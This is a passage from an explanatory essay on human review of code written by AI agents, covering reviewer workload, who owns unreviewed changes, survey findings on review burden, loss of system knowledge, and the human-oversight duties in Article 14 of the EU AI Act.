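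Even a short list can produce a lot of reading. If 5% of 30,000 daily changes fall into reserved categories and each takes 15 minutes to review, people need 375 hours a day, or 188 reviewers at two hours each. Few engineers know the payment system well enough to approve changes to it, so that work would fall on a small group. Harm can also start outside the list. None of the three changes that together leaked the online shop's customer addresses touched security code or payments, so all three would have gone through unread. Companies also add to such lists after each accident but rarely have a reason to remove anything, so a short list may grow.

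Developers at Google review the code that AI writes, which has grown from 25% of the company's new code in October 2024 to 75%, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that some parts of AI research and development are becoming automated "but humans remain involved," and that the process as a whole has not sped up significantly.

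The 88% counts changes that people helped produce, whether or not anyone approved them. A developer who tells an agent to try another approach has steered the change but may not have read the result. The other 12% may have gone to a reviewer after an agent finished them alone. The figure suggests that most changes at Google DeepMind still have a person who knows why they exist, which plan-level approval is also supposed to ensure, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone would notice a fault in them.

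### Who answers for a change that nobody read?

Osmani's rule is that whoever merges a change owns it, because a company can't wake a model at night to repair a fault or hold it responsible afterwards. Bakker instead puts the responsibility on the developer who opened the pull request, whether or not an agent wrote it. That developer must know how the program's behaviour and public interfaces have changed, what the risks are and what is still missing, but doesn't need to know every line.

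The choice between them affects who does the work. If the person who merges a change is responsible for it, a developer can submit ten hastily prepared changes and leave a colleague to find out whether they are safe. In the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 43% of the 128 respondents who gave usable answers about unequal effort described strain or frustration at doing work the submitter had skipped. One complained of people "treating the reviewer as a human debugger to clean up after their bot." The paper calls this transferred work "reviewability debt", which arises when a change looks finished but the reviewer still has to work out what it is for, whether it works and who will look after it.

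In about 61% of those 128 answers, respondents said AI-written work was acceptable if the person submitting it understood it, checked it and could answer questions. Of all respondents, 42% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code before they start reviewing an AI-written change, and 65% are more likely to put off the review if the description is vague or generic. Respondents came partly from projects where agents were already active and partly from LinkedIn, and people annoyed by AI submissions may have been more likely to answer, so the survey is better evidence of what reviewers want than of how common the problem is.

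Making the submitter responsible puts the burden on the person who can reduce it with the least effort. A developer who has just discussed a task with an agent can explain its purpose in a minute, while a reviewer may need half an hour to work it out from the code. The rule is harder to apply in open source, where a stranger can submit a change and never return. Whoever merges the change will have to maintain it regardless, so maintainers have good reason to ask for more before they accept it. In a company, the author can answer for what the change does, and the approver for letting it into the shared code.

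The person who reviews an agent's work is often the developer who started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in a large set of public projects, 40.1% of agents' pull requests were examined only by that developer. By the same measure, 21.5% of people's pull requests lacked an independent reviewer. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. Encouragingly, the same data show that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 towards the normal share for people's work, about 14%, by early 2026.

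Company data suggest the opposite. Osmani cites a March 2026 report by Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and tracked 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high use of AI, the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Osmani stresses that nobody had decided to stop reviewing. The merge button still records a name for each of those changes, so the rule that whoever merges a change owns it would identify someone to blame, but it would not have made anyone review the change.

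Ownership also means less when one person owns many changes. At Chen's rate of 40 changes a day, an eight-hour day leaves 12 minutes for each, including planning, and the yearly total is nearly 10,000. Chen can accept this because any failure would mostly hurt Chen's own business. An employee who had to answer for that many changes without time to understand them would have the kind of responsibility without power that makes oversight an illusion. A fairer rule would limit how many changes one person may own, and a manager could test the limit by picking a merged change at random and asking its owner to explain it.

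Ronacher compares the situation with the textile industry, where weavers stopped being individually responsible for bad cloth and the factory replaced it. Software companies could likewise take responsibility for faults themselves instead of tracing them to individuals. That would be more honest than pretending an approver had read everything. But a company can't replace a customer's leaked address the way a factory replaces cloth. Ronacher does not expect responsibility to disappear, because society will demand that somebody take it, and thinks people will remain the limit on speed as long as they are responsible.

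### When nobody knows the whole system

Ronacher also reports that more and more developers say they no longer know what is in their own code. Nobody ever knew everything in a large system. Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team told Willison that a code base may be the only complete description of what a program does, because no one knows every branch. Until recently, though, each part usually had an author who understood it when they wrote it. If the reviewer skims an agent's change or never sees it, there may be no one who has ever understood that change.

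The effect on a team can be sudden. Suppose a system has 100 parts, three engineers understand each part, and each engineer is unavailable a tenth of the time, independently of the others. On an average day, 0.1 parts have nobody available who understands them (100 × 0.1³). If only one engineer understands each part, the number is 10 (100 × 0.1). The system may run normally in both cases, and the difference may not show until one of those ten parts fails.

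Another agent can often explain or repair the code, and this gets easier as models improve. But a team that relies on this has to trust the agent's explanation, and will need it most when an agent's earlier change has just failed. Osmani calls an AI reviewer's unexamined approval "borrowed confidence." People who no longer understand a system themselves can't tell when that confidence is misplaced.

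Teams can recover some of the lost knowledge. Agents reason about alternatives as they work, but most tools discard that reasoning once the diff is ready. Osmani suggests keeping a decision log with each pull request to record what the agent was trying to do and what it rejected. In the discount fix, one line saying that the agent had chosen the shop's time zone over the customer's would save a later engineer an hour of searching. The Claude Code team sometimes prepares a separate explanation of a complex change for its reviewers. People have to read these records to understand the change, but they can do so later, when they need to.

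People also learn from each other during review, and the survey suggests they learn less when AI wrote the code. Of 195 substantive answers about how communication had changed, 28% described a shift from teaching to a brisker, more transactional tone. Some respondents had stopped writing long educational comments on what looked like unedited AI output. A few teams now put the lesson in the agents' instruction files instead, which improves later changes but doesn't teach the junior engineers who would once have learned from the comments. Some of today's juniors will have to approve reserved changes in ten years' time, so a team may want them to read some changes for practice even when the code needs no further check.

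### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse that output, and to stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

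High-risk systems fall into two groups. One is AI in products that already need safety approval under EU law, such as medical devices and lifts. The other is AI for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, policing, border control, and safety components of critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. A system in the second group can be exempt from the high-risk label if it only does a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.

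An ordinary coding agent is on neither list, so Article 14 does not require anyone to read the online shop's discount fix. If the same agent wrote code for a product that ranks job applicants, the article would apply to that product. Employers using the product would need to be able to oversee the rankings, but the law would still not require a person to approve each change to the code.

Article 14 also does not generally require approval before every output takes effect. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a company could in some cases let a system act and give people the means to reverse the result. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work where it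 would be disproportionate. This is a rare case of a legislator choosing propose-first for a whole category of decisions.

The duty was due to begin on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 delayed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. This gives companies more time to work out what effective oversight means when a system makes thousands of decisions a day.

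The Act differs from Osmani and Bakker on responsibility because it places its duties on organisations. Article 14 sets duties for providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer could hardly meet that requirement by giving one recruiter 2,000 rankings to approve in an eight-hour day, because the recruiter would have about 14 seconds for each.
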